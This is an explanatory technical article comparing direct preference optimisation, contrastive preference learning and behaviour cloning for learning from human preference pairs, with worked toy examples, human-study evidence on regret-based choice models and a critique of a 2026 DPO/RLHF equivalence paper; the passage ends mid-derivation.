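# Direct preference optimisation and contrastive policy learning: how the objectives relate and when they reduce to behaviour cloning

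## Preference pairs, policies and behaviour cloning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and contrastive preference learning (CPL) are methods for training a language model or a robot controller from human comparisons. A person looks at two answers from a chatbot, or two short clips of a robot arm, and says which is better. Training then raises the probability of the preferred behaviour relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO for language models. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced CPL and tested it mostly on simulated robots. Each method trains by minimising a single loss function, which is a number computed from the data. Earlier methods first trained a separate model of human approval and then used reinforcement learning, which optimises a score by trial and error.

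Behaviour cloning is a much simpler way to use comparisons. It discards the rejected option in each pair and trains the policy to imitate the preferred one. Whether DPO and CPL do anything that cloning doesn't, and when they reduce to it, depends a good deal on what one assumes a human choice means.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a contrastive loss as one computed by comparing examples with each other rather than from each example on its own. The phrase "contrastive policy learning" could refer to either of two methods. CPL applies a contrastive loss directly to the policy. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) develops CLIC, or Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections, for robots whose human teacher steps in to correct them.

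### States, actions and policies

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A state, s, is the situation the system is in, such as a chatbot's prompt or a robot's camera image and joint positions. An action, a, is what the system does in that state. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes this policy. A reward, r(s,a), is a number that scores an action in a state. The person making the comparisons is assumed to have some reward in mind but never writes it down. When rewards arrive over many steps, a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts for 0.9³, about 0.73.

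In a one-step problem, the model receives a prompt, gives one response, and the interaction ends. Language model researchers usually treat the entire response as a single action, however long it is. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adopts this convention and describes it as common in the literature. In a sequential problem, each action affects the next state, so an action can be good or bad because of where it leads. Robot control is sequential, and so is a conversation with several turns, which is why Hejna and colleagues object to treating chatbots as a one-step problem.

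In a one-step problem, a preference pair is two actions, (a+, a−), where a+ is the one the person preferred. In a sequential problem, people usually compare segments, which are short runs of states and actions. The symbol τ stands for a segment, τ+ for the preferred one and τ− for the rejected one.

A toy problem with one state and three actions will help with nearly everything that follows. It is similar to a small problem that Hejna and colleagues work through in an appendix. The state is the question of whether a person standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China. Action 1 is "no" with an explanation, action 2 is a bare "no", and action 3 is "yes", a popular mistake. Their rewards are 1.79, 1.10 and 0 (the natural logarithms of 6, 3 and 1, which keep the arithmetic simple). The target policy will turn out to be π* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

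### What behaviour cloning copies

Behaviour cloning (BC) is supervised learning on recorded actions. Given a collection of pairs (s, a), it minimises the average of

−log π(a|s)

which is small when the policy gives high probability to the actions in the recordings. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) credits the method to work by Pomerleau in 1989. When the policy is a language model, people call the same procedure supervised fine-tuning.

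Suppose that action a makes up a fraction p(a|s) of the recordings in state s. With enough recordings, the average loss in that state is

−Σ p(a|s) log π(a|s) = H(p) + KL(p‖π)

where the sum runs over actions. H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy of the recordings, a measure of how spread out they are. KL(p‖π) = Σ p log(p/π) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is also lopsided: going from π* to a policy that picks uniformly among the three actions it is 0.20, and going the other way it is 0.24.

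Training does not change H(p), so it can lower the loss only by bringing π closer to p, and the loss is smallest when π = p. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) gives this calculation for expert demonstrations, where copying p is the goal. The calculation does not involve reward, so it applies equally to recordings of people who are wrong.

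Suppose half the recorded answers about the Great Wall are "yes", with a full split of p = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). A perfect clone also answers "yes" half the time, and its average loss is 1.03. The policy π* answers correctly nine times in ten, but its average loss on the same recordings is 1.61. The BC loss therefore ranks the clone above π*, even though π* is more often correct. Rafailov and colleagues raise a similar concern at the start of their paper. They argue that a language model should know about a misconception that 50% of people hold, but should not assert it in 50% of its answers.

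If the recordings instead came from π* itself, then p = π* and cloning would recover the optimal policy without rewards or comparisons. A cloned policy is therefore as good as the policy that produced its data. The interesting case is in between, where the recordings vary in quality but someone has marked which ones are better.

The condition "with enough recordings" matters, especially in sequential problems. Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that BC recovers the expert's policy exactly at its optimum, but that other imitation methods beat it by a wide margin on simulated control tasks when demonstrations are few. One explanation is that a small error takes the robot into a state that the recordings don't cover, where the clone is likely to err again. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) describes such errors as compounding over time. A one-step problem doesn't have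 this problem, because the model's answer doesn't affect the next prompt.

### The regularised optimal policy

If the policy shouldn't copy the recordings, what should it be? The obvious candidate always takes the action with the highest reward, which in the toy problem means action 1 every time. DPO and CPL both aim at something softer. In the version that CPL uses, known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the best policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. For a single state and a single step, that means maximising

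Σ π(a) [r(a) − α log π(a)]

The part with the logarithm is α times the policy's entropy, so the temperature α sets the weight on entropy. In a sequential problem, the objective sums the same bracketed expression over time, multiplying the term at step t by γ^t.

This has an exact solution. Define a distribution q(a) = exp(r(a)/α)/Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = α log q + α log Z. Put that into the objective and it becomes

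−α KL(π‖q) + α log Z

The term α log Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero when π = q. So the optimal policy is π*(a) = exp(r(a)/α)/Z. In the toy problem with α = 1, the exponentials of the rewards are 6, 3 and 1, so Z is 10 and the optimal policy is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Lowering α to 0.5 sharpens this to (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), and raising it to 2 flattens it to (0.47, 0.33, 0.19). At α = 1, the optimal policy still gives wrong answers 10% of the time because the objective favours variety as well as high reward.

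With language models the usual choice is a slightly different regulariser. The policy pays a penalty of β KL(π‖π_ref) for departing from a frozen reference policy π_ref, which is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the learned reward is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. The derivation runs as before. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of the course that goes with his book, sets it out line by line, and it ends at

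π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

The regularised optimal policy scales each action's probability under the reference policy up or down according to its reward. If the reference is the clone from the last example, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and β = 1, the optimal policy is (0.46, 0.35, 0.19). The rate of wrong answers falls from 50% to 19%, and it stops there because reducing it further would increase the penalty more than the reward. If the reference policy is uniform, the formula again gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the entropy bonus is a special case of the KL penalty.

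### Value, advantage and regret

In a sequential problem the reward for an action is a poor guide to how good the action was. Reinforcement learning has better ones. The optimal value V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the optimal policy can expect from state s onwards, including any entropy bonus. Q*(s,a) is the total from taking action a first and acting optimally after that, so it equals r(s,a) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The optimal advantage is the difference

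A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

and regret is the same quantity with the sign flipped: how much the action gives up compared with acting optimally.

In a corridor with a reward of 1 for stepping onto the goal, γ = 0.9 and no entropy bonus, the value two steps from the goal is 0.9. A step in the wrong direction leaves three steps to go, where the value is 0.81, so Q* for that step is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. Its advantage is about −0.17 and its regret about 0.17. A step in the right direction has an advantage of 0. Both steps have an immediate reward of 0, so one couldn't tell them apart by immediate reward alone.

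The toy problem has only one step, so Q* is the reward. π* has an average reward of 1.40 and an entropy of 0.90, so its value is 2.30. Subtracting this value from each reward gives the advantages.

| Action | Reward | Share of recordings | π* (α = 1) | Advantage | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "no", explained | 1.79 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2: bare "no" | 1.10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.20 |
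| 3: "yes" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 2.30 |

Two things in the table look odd. Even the best action has some regret. That's because the value of 2.30 includes the bonus for randomness, and an agent that always took action 1 would forgo it. Also, the advantages are exactly the logarithms of the probabilities in π*. This holds in general: under the entropy bonus, A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s), and CPL rests on that identity. (For their own three-action problem, Hejna and colleagues write that the advantage equals the reward. Strictly it equals the reward minus a constant, which is 2.30 here.)

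### From a comparison to a policy

People are inconsistent when they compare things, and a learner needs some model of the noise. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model each option has a score, and a person prefers the first option to the second with probability

σ(score of the first − score of the second)

where σ(z) = 1/(1+exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Use the toy rewards as scores, and people prefer action 1 to action 2 two times in three, and action 1 to action 3 six times in seven. Only differences matter. Add 100 to every reward and all these probabilities stay where they were. The model is also silent about what the score is a score *of*.

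The standard way to get from comparisons to a policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages after supervised fine-tuning. In the first stage, people compare pairs of responses sampled from the fine-tuned model, and researchers fit a reward model, a neural network r_φ, by minimising −log σ(r_φ(s,a+) − r_φ(s,a−)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with the network's output as the score. In the second stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), repeatedly samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and updates the policy, with the KL penalty in place. RLHF produced the first widely used chatbots, but it is complicated. Rafailov and colleagues stress the computation needed to train several models and to sample throughout training. Hejna and colleagues stress the noisy gradients and unstable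 value estimates of reinforcement learning in long tasks. Lambert adds that the learned reward is at best a proxy for what people want, so optimising it too hard harms the policy. DPO and CPL are both meant to replace the two stages with a single supervised loss on the pairs.

Methods that learn from preference pairs differ in what they treat a choice as evidence of. Suppose a person prefers a "no" with an explanation to a "yes". Behaviour cloning on the preferred answers treats the explained "no" as exactly the right answer. DPO treats the choice as a noisy sign that the answer has a higher reward, and CPL treats it as a noisy sign of lower regret. In a sequential problem, reward and regret can favour different answers. CLIC starts from a robot's action and a teacher's correction of it, and uses the correction to define a set of actions, at least one of which is right.

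## The view that a preference reveals reward: direct preference optimisation

DPO and RLHF both treat a choice as a noisy sign of higher reward. RLHF uses reinforcement learning to maximise that reward minus the KL penalty, even though the maximisation has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that solution to write the reward in terms of the policy, which let them fit the policy to the choices directly.

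### From the objective to the loss

For a prompt s, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

Σ π(a|s) r(s,a) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The steps that solved the problem with an entropy bonus turn this into

−β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(s)

where π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β)/Z(s), as before, and Z(s) = Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β). Only the KL term depends on the policy, so π* is the one optimal policy.

For a language model this formula is hard to use as it stands, because Z(s) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues point out that it is expensive even to estimate. They rearrange the formula to give the reward:

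r(s,a) = β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + β log Z(s)

The awkward sum is still there, but it now depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(s) cancels. The probability that a person prefers a+ to a− is

σ(β log(π*(a+|s)/π_ref(a+|s)) − β log(π*(a−|s)/π_ref(a−|s)))

with no reward and no Z(s) in it. The last step puts the policy in training, π, where π* was, and looks for the policy under which the recorded choices are most probable. That means minimising the average over all pairs of

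−log σ(β log(π(a+|s)/π_ref(a+|s)) − β log(π(a−|s)/π_ref(a−|s)))

which is the DPO loss.

In the Great Wall example, with reference policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and β = 1, Z is 2.6 and the optimal policy is (0.46, 0.35, 0.19). The values of log(π*/π_ref) are 0.84, 0.14 and −0.96, which are the true rewards of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, each reduced by log Z = 0.96. This shared term cancels when we compare the explained "no" with the "yes", so the difference is still 1.79 and people still prefer the explained "no" six times in seven.

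Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses nothing by working with these shifted rewards. Adding a number that depends only on the prompt changes neither people's choices nor the optimal policy, so comparisons can't reveal that number, and finding the optimal policy doesn't require it. Among all the rewards that differ only by such a shift, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref), and DPO finds that one. The shift also cancels in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings of several responses.

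Training with this loss takes little compute because it involves no sampling, and each pair requires only the log-probabilities of two responses under two models, one of which is frozen. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

### The gradient and its weight

Call the expression inside σ the margin, m. It is the reward gap that the current policy implies. The derivative of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), so the gradient of the loss on one pair is

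−β σ(−m) [∇log π(a+|s) − ∇log π(a−|s)]

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The weight σ(−m) sets the size of the step, and it equals the probability that the current policy's implied reward gives to the choice the person did *not* make. Training normally starts with π = π_ref, so m = 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair with m = −2, which the policy ranks wrongly, has a weight of 0.88. At m = 2 the weight is 0.12. (An appendix to the paper prints this weight with the sign reversed, which would concentrate training on the pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. The main text has it right.)

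Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight, a baseline called unlikelihood that raises log π(a+|s) and lowers log π(a−|s). A model trained this way to summarise forum posts repeated the word "when" over and over. They attribute this to the unconstrained minimisation of log π(a−|s), which has no lower limit, so the loss can keep improving as the rejected response becomes less likely.

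The weight also determines the margin at which DPO training converges. Suppose many people compare the same two responses and a fraction p of them choose a+. Those choices push the margin up with strength pσ(−m), and the opposite choices push it down with strength (1 − p)σ(m). The net push is p − σ(m), which is zero when σ(m) = p. If six people in seven choose a+, the margin settles at log 6, or 1.79, the true reward gap. If everyone chooses a+, or if the dataset has only one label for the pair, the margin keeps growing.

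### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with a single reward behind all their choices. No single reward can explain the choices of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so neither a reward model nor DPO can fit those preferences.

DPO also needs a one-step choice from a shared prompt. If a person compared answers to two different prompts, β log Z(s) would take two different values and wouldn't cancel. Segments of robot behaviour pose a similar problem because they pass through different states, and CPL avoids it by changing what a preference is assumed to reveal.

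The reference policy also has to give every response some probability, or the ratio π/π_ref is undefined, and the comparisons have to link the responses together. If people only ever compare the explained "no" with the bare "no", the loss determines the ratio between those two probabilities but not the probability of "yes". Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both responses from the reference policy and asking people to choose between them. In practice, researchers often reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the preferred responses and use the result as π_ref. DPO training then starts from a behaviour clone of the preferred responses.

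Finally, the policy has to be able to represent π*. The proof lets the policy be any distribution, but a neural network with finitely many parameters can only approximate an arbitrary distribution. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact condition for a simple case. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, and the policy is log-linear, meaning that its probabilities are proportional to the exponential of such a sum. If the reference policy is also log-linear, and the policy's features can express everything that the reward's features can, some log-linear policy is optimal and DPO can reach it.

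### When the optimal policy favours the rejected response

None of these assumptions makes the optimal policy favour the response that people prefer. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the preferred one has a reward higher by 1, β = 1, and the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of only 0.1. The reference odds are 1:9. Dividing the formula for π*(a+|s) by the one for π*(a−|s) gives

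π*(a+|s)/π*(a−|s) = (1/9) × exp(1/1) = e/9 ≈ 0.30

The optimal policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.23, up from 0.1, but still gives the rejected response 0.77. Raising the preferred response's probability further would add more to the KL penalty than to the reward. With β below about 0.46, the preferred response becomes the more likely one, and at β = 0.1 the odds are over 2,000 to 1 in its favour.

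Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that cases like this break the link between the two methods. Write δ(π) for the log-odds log π(a+|s) − log π(a−|s), and Δr for the reward gap. The optimal policy has δ(π*) = δ(π_ref) + Δr/β, so it favours the preferred response only if

δ(π_ref) > −Δr/β

Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF have the same objective if and only if this holds for every pair in the data. When it fails, they argue, RLHF's best policy has negative log-odds, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the log-odds rise without limit. DPO and RLHF must then optimise towards different policies.

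The example does not support this. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 1, they choose the better response 73% of the time. DPO training converges when σ(m) = 0.73, so m = 1, which gives odds of e/9 for the better response. DPO and RLHF therefore produce exactly the same policy, which favours the worse response.

The theorem's result depends on a change of labels partway through the proof. The half that shows agreement uses Bradley–Terry choices, where people sometimes pick the worse response. The half that shows disagreement always gives each pair the same label. With labels like that, the DPO margin grows forever under *any* reference policy, including one that already favours every preferred response, and the step that lowers the DPO loss below its value at π* never uses the condition on π_ref. So whether DPO and RLHF agree seems to depend on the noise in the labels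 rather than the sign of δ(π*). Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind the DPO loss holds whatever the sign.

Their practical worry is sounder. The DPO loss measures improvement over the reference policy, so it can fall far while the policy still favours the rejected response. In the example, with a single label, the loss starts at 0.69 and is 0.31 when the odds reach 0.30. By the time the odds are even, the weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.1. Yang and colleagues compare DPO to a ranking loss with a target. For very large β, the loss on a pair disappears as soon as δ(π) exceeds δ(π_ref), which is a very low target if the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response.

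Yang and colleagues find that the condition fails for 45.5% of the pairs in their dataset when β = 0.1 and the model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. The term Δr/β averages only 0.20, while δ(π_ref) has a standard deviation of 46.69. If a pair started at log-odds of −47, the weight would fall below 0.01 before the odds became even, so the policy could easily get stuck.

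The 45.5% needs careful interpretation, though. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), so long responses tend to have lower probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality. The reference policy may favour many of the rejected responses simply because they're shorter. The rewards also look too small. An average Δr/β of 0.20 implies an average reward gap of 0.02, at which people who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model would pick the better response only 50.5% of the time. But a larger reward scale wouldn't correct the ranking in most of these pairs, since even a reward gap of 1 would add only 10 to log-odds that vary by tens.

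### A constraint and its price

Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds κ times the average δ(π) over the preference pairs to the RLHF objective (they write κ as γ). This bonus rewards the policy for favouring the preferred response outright. When κ = 0, the method is ordinary DPO.

With the bonus, the optimal policy no longer has a closed form. The condition for the optimum contains 1/π*(a|s), which nobody knows before training, so Yang and colleagues substitute 1/π_ref(a|s). The loss on a pair becomes

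−log σ(m − κ[1/π_ref(a+|s) + 1/π_ref(a−|s)])

In the two-response example, the bracket is 10 + 1.11 = 11.11. The policy has to make up a shortfall of log 9 − 1, about 1.20, so it favours the preferred response for any κ above 0.11. But calculating that threshold requires the true reward gap, which the method is supposed to do without, so in practice κ is another setting to tune. In the reported tests, performance is best at κ = 0.25 and drops sharply below 0.2.

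The bonus also overrides the trade-off set by the KL penalty. At κ = 0.25, the example's policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.83. On the original objective, reward minus KL penalty, that policy scores −0.64, compared with 0.16 for the RLHF optimum and 0.10 for the untrained reference policy. Whether the lower score is acceptable depends on how far one trusts the labels over the reference policy. Yang and colleagues warn that adhering more closely to the data may amplify its biases.

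A response of a few hundred tokens might have a probability of e^−200 under the reference policy, which makes the reciprocal e^200. Taken literally, the formula would then keep the weight at 1 for every pair, which is the unweighted training that produced strings of "when". The implementation presumably rescales the probabilities.

The experiments favour CPO, particularly when the reference policy is bad. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chatbot queries, CPO wins 32.6% of comparisons and DPO 28.9%. Yang and colleagues then deliberately degraded the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges pairs of answers, CPO then scored 27.6% after a correction for length and DPO 17.2%. CPO also did worse than with the normal reference policy, where it scored 34.0% with the same judge. All of these tests use one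 8-billion-parameter model.

A stricter version requires δ(π) to exceed a chosen target on every pair. It sets the correction by assuming the worst case, a reward gap of zero, so it doesn't need the true gap. If the reference policy falls short of the target, the correction cancels δ(π_ref) almost entirely, and the reference policy has almost no effect for that pair. Yang and colleagues prove guarantees for this version but don't test it. They test a similar method, DPO with negative values of δ(π_ref) replaced by zero, which scores 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, about ten points below CPO.

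### DPO and reward models with limited data

Two methods with the same optimum can still differ in how close they get to it with n preference pairs. Nika and colleagues study this for the linear rewards and log-linear policies described above, with Bradley–Terry labels and finitely many prompts and responses. They measure how far the learned policy's average true reward falls short of the best achievable without a KL penalty. If the reward has d_R features, the policy has d_P features, and each method solves its optimisation problem exactly, the shortfall from limited data is of order

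√(d_R/n) for RLHF, and d_P/(βn) for DPO

Regularisation also adds to each method's suboptimality, by at most order β times the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference. The hidden constants depend on coverage and grow when the pairs barely differ in some feature.

With a fixed β, DPO's error shrinks faster than RLHF's as data accumulates, but it starts out larger. With 100 features for both the reward and the policy, β = 0.1 and constants ignored, the expressions give 0.32 for RLHF and 1.0 for DPO at 1,000 pairs. They are equal at 10,000 pairs, and at a million they give 0.01 for RLHF and 0.001 for DPO. Nika and colleagues remark that language models usually have fewer pairs than features, which would favour RLHF. That is an extrapolation, since language models aren't log-linear and the DPO bound itself requires n to be large enough.

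RLHF can fit its reward model and then set the temperature β close to zero, which removes the error from regularisation. DPO has β in the denominator of its error, so a small β increases the error, while a large one keeps the policy close to the reference. The best compromise is a β of order √(d_P/n), which gives DPO an error of the same order. The two methods' errors then shrink at the same rate in n, and the comparison depends on whether the reward or the policy has more features. If people's tastes are simple but acting on them is complicated, a separate reward model has the advantage.

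DPO does better than RLHF when the reward model has the wrong form. If the closest linear reward differs from the true one by up to ε, the RLHF bound includes an extra error of 2ε that more data does not remove. DPO does not fit a linear reward, and with β of order 1/√n its extra error shrinks as the data grows.

These bounds assume exact optimisation, but in practice how well a method optimises may matter more. In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and plotted the reward that each policy earned against its KL divergence from the reference. DPO earned more than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO was trained with the true reward. That version of PPO had no reward-model error, so its deficit must come from the reinforcement learning. On summaries of forum posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat human-written summaries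 about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues did little tuning of β.

Nika and colleagues expect the gap between d_R and d_P to be wider in sequential problems, where the reward can be as simple as a point for reaching the goal but the policy has to encode how to get there from every state. They extend DPO to sequential problems in which the outcome of each action is certain, still assuming that people compare total discounted reward. To make the normalising terms cancel, they have to replace the policy's action probabilities in the loss with how often the policy visits each state-action pair, which is much harder to compute.

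## The view that a preference reveals regret: contrastive preference learning

Hejna and colleagues argue for regret using a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. Two segments stop short of the goal, but the robot moves towards it in one and away from it in the other. Both have a total reward of 0, so a Bradley–Terry model that uses this total as the score predicts that people will choose each segment half the time. Presumably, almost everyone would choose the one in which the robot moves towards the goal.

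Regret distinguishes the two segments. In the corridor from earlier, with γ = 0.9, suppose both segments start four steps from the goal and last two steps. The starting state has a value of 0.73. Walking towards the goal loses no value, so that segment has a regret of 0. Walking away leaves the robot six steps from the goal, where the value is 0.59, or 0.48 after discounting for the two steps already taken. That segment's regret is therefore 0.73 − 0.48 = 0.25.

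### Scoring a segment by its regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret as a general model of how people compare segments. They call the total reward within a segment its partial return. If the outcome of every action is certain, a segment of k steps that starts in s₀ and ends in s_k has

regret(τ) = V*(s₀) − [partial return + γ^k V*(s_k)]

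Partial return is one of the three terms. The other two, the values of the states where the segment starts and ends, can reverse a comparison. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. Partial return favours the first car because the scrape reduces reward and the speeding doesn't, but regret favours the second.

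When outcomes are partly random, Knox and colleagues define regret as the discounted sum of V*(s) − Q*(s,a), or −A*(s,a), over the segment. This measures how much expected return each decision loses compared with the best action, regardless of luck. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a bad decision even in a segment where the ticket wins.

The probability that a person prefers τ+ to τ− is

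σ(regret(τ−) − regret(τ+))

As with any Bradley–Terry model, the scale of the reward determines how noisy the choices are. A regret gap of 0.25 means that people choose the better corridor segment only 56% of the time. If the goal's reward were 10, they would choose it 92% of the time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a similar example in which every step has a reward of −1. Two two-step segments both have a partial return of −2, but the one with only wrong moves has a regret of 4, because each wrong move wastes one step and requires another to undo it. Under the regret model, people would choose the other segment 98% of the time.

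### The human evidence

To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and taught them to drive a simulated delivery van around a grid of streets. Reaching the destination earned 50 pretend dollars, and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After practice drives, each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments on a 10×10 map. The researchers discarded data from people who did badly on a comprehension test and from anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

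They then measured how well each model predicted choices it had not been fitted to. They scored each model by the average of −log(probability given to the actual choice), so lower is better.

| Model of the choice | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicts people's choices better than the partial-return model, but neither predicts them especially well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual choice a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin flip. In a separate test limited to pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects still tended to choose the segment that had improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This seems to be more direct evidence that people consider more than the reward earned within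 a segment.

Knox and colleagues also fitted reward functions to the choices and computed the best policy for each. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often than partial return. If anything, the comparison favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences specifically to improve its results. They did this because partial return produced policies worse than driving at random when fitted to the first batch alone.

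The study is limited as support for CPL. It used one small map, and the subjects had learned the exact reward function beforehand. Every move had a deterministic outcome, so the study couldn't test whether people ignore luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is worded. The regret model also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, which is less plausible for a task they don't understand. The study measured regret against an ordinary optimal policy, whose actions have zero regret. CPL measures it against the regularised optimal policy, under which every action has some regret, though the difference shrinks as α approaches zero. Knox and Scott Niekum co-wrote both the study and the CPL paper, so the two aren't independent.

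### What choices can reveal about the reward

Even if people could be trained to choose by partial return, there would be reasons to prefer that they choose by regret. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices made by regret are enough to recover the set of optimal policies, whether or not the choices are noisy. Segments with zero regret rank above all others, and these are exactly the segments made up of optimal actions, so the ranking identifies the optimal actions in every state.

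Partial return offers no such guarantee. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning some prize or losing 10. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. But someone who always picks the segment with more reward ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in either case. Their choices can't show whether the risk is worth taking. (Noisy choices could, since how often people pick the prize would depend on its size.)

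A more practical problem arises in tasks that end when the robot reaches the goal. If the reward is −1 per step, the best policy is to finish quickly. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, the best policy is never to finish. But this change adds the same amount to the partial returns of two segments of equal length, so it doesn't affect choices based on partial return, even when those choices are noisy. In the delivery tasks, Knox and colleagues found that the partial return model did catastrophically badly unless they added a workaround.

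They also point out that comparing single actions by immediate reward provides no information about the discount factor. They present this as relevant to language models, where the usual segment is one complete response. But if the interaction ends after one response, the discount factor has no effect on the optimal policy, so the objection applies only to conversations that continue.

### From regret to a loss

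Earlier methods based on regret were hard to scale because calculating regret requires the optimal value function for the reward being learned, and that function changes at every training step. Knox and colleagues approximated the function with a set of policies computed in advance, which was feasible on a small grid. Hejna and colleagues avoid the calculation by choosing a setting in which the policy already determines the advantage.

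Their starting point is the regret preference model, written in terms of the optimal advantage. The probability that a person prefers τ+ to τ− is

σ(Σ_{τ+} γ^t A*(s_t,a_t) − Σ_{τ−} γ^t A*(s_t,a_t))

where each sum runs over the steps of one segment.

The next step is the identity A* = α log π*. With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy in state s maximises

Σ π(a|s) [Q*(s,a) − α log π(a|s)]

This is the one-step problem from the first section with Q* in place of the reward, because Q* already includes everything that happens later. It therefore has the same solution, π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s,a)/α)/Z(s), and the maximum it reaches is V*(s) = α log Z(s). Taking the logarithm of the solution gives

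α log π*(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = A*(s,a)

CPL avoids DPO's need for a shared prompt by scoring segments by their advantage. Subtracting the value of the state, α log Z(s), from Q* gives the advantage, so no log Z(s) term is left to cancel between segments. People can therefore compare segments that pass through completely different states.

Substituting the identity into the preference model removes the advantage altogether. The last step is the same as in DPO, with π in place of π*, and it gives the CPL loss, which is the average over all pairs of

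−log σ(α Σ_{τ+} γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) − α Σ_{τ−} γ^t log π(a_t|s_t))

Each segment's score is the discounted sum of its actions' log-probabilities under the policy, multiplied by α. In the corridor, a policy that picks each direction with probability 0.5 gives both two-step segments the same score, so the loss is 0.69. When α = 1, a policy that steps towards the goal with probability 0.8 gives the segment that moves towards the goal a score of −0.42 and the one that moves away a score of −3.06. The margin is 2.63 and the loss falls to 0.07.

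The gradient has the same weight as in DPO, σ(−m), where m is now the difference between the segment scores. A training step raises the log-probability of every action in the preferred segment, including any mistakes, and lowers that of every action in the rejected one. Later actions count for less when γ is below 1. A single pair doesn't identify which actions were responsible for the choice, so CPL has to learn this from many overlapping comparisons.

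Hejna and colleagues chose the name contrastive preference learning because the loss is a case of noise contrastive estimation, which trains a model to tell a positive example from a negative one. If people rank several segments instead of comparing two, the loss becomes InfoNCE, which is commonly used to train image and text models. The derivation also works with a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus.

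### Why the policy can replace the advantage function

It would seem natural to train a network to output advantages directly, in the way that RLHF trains a reward model, and to extract a policy from it afterwards. The trouble is that most functions of states and actions aren't optimal advantages. Since A* = α log π*, a valid advantage has to satisfy

Σ exp(A*(s,a)/α) = 1

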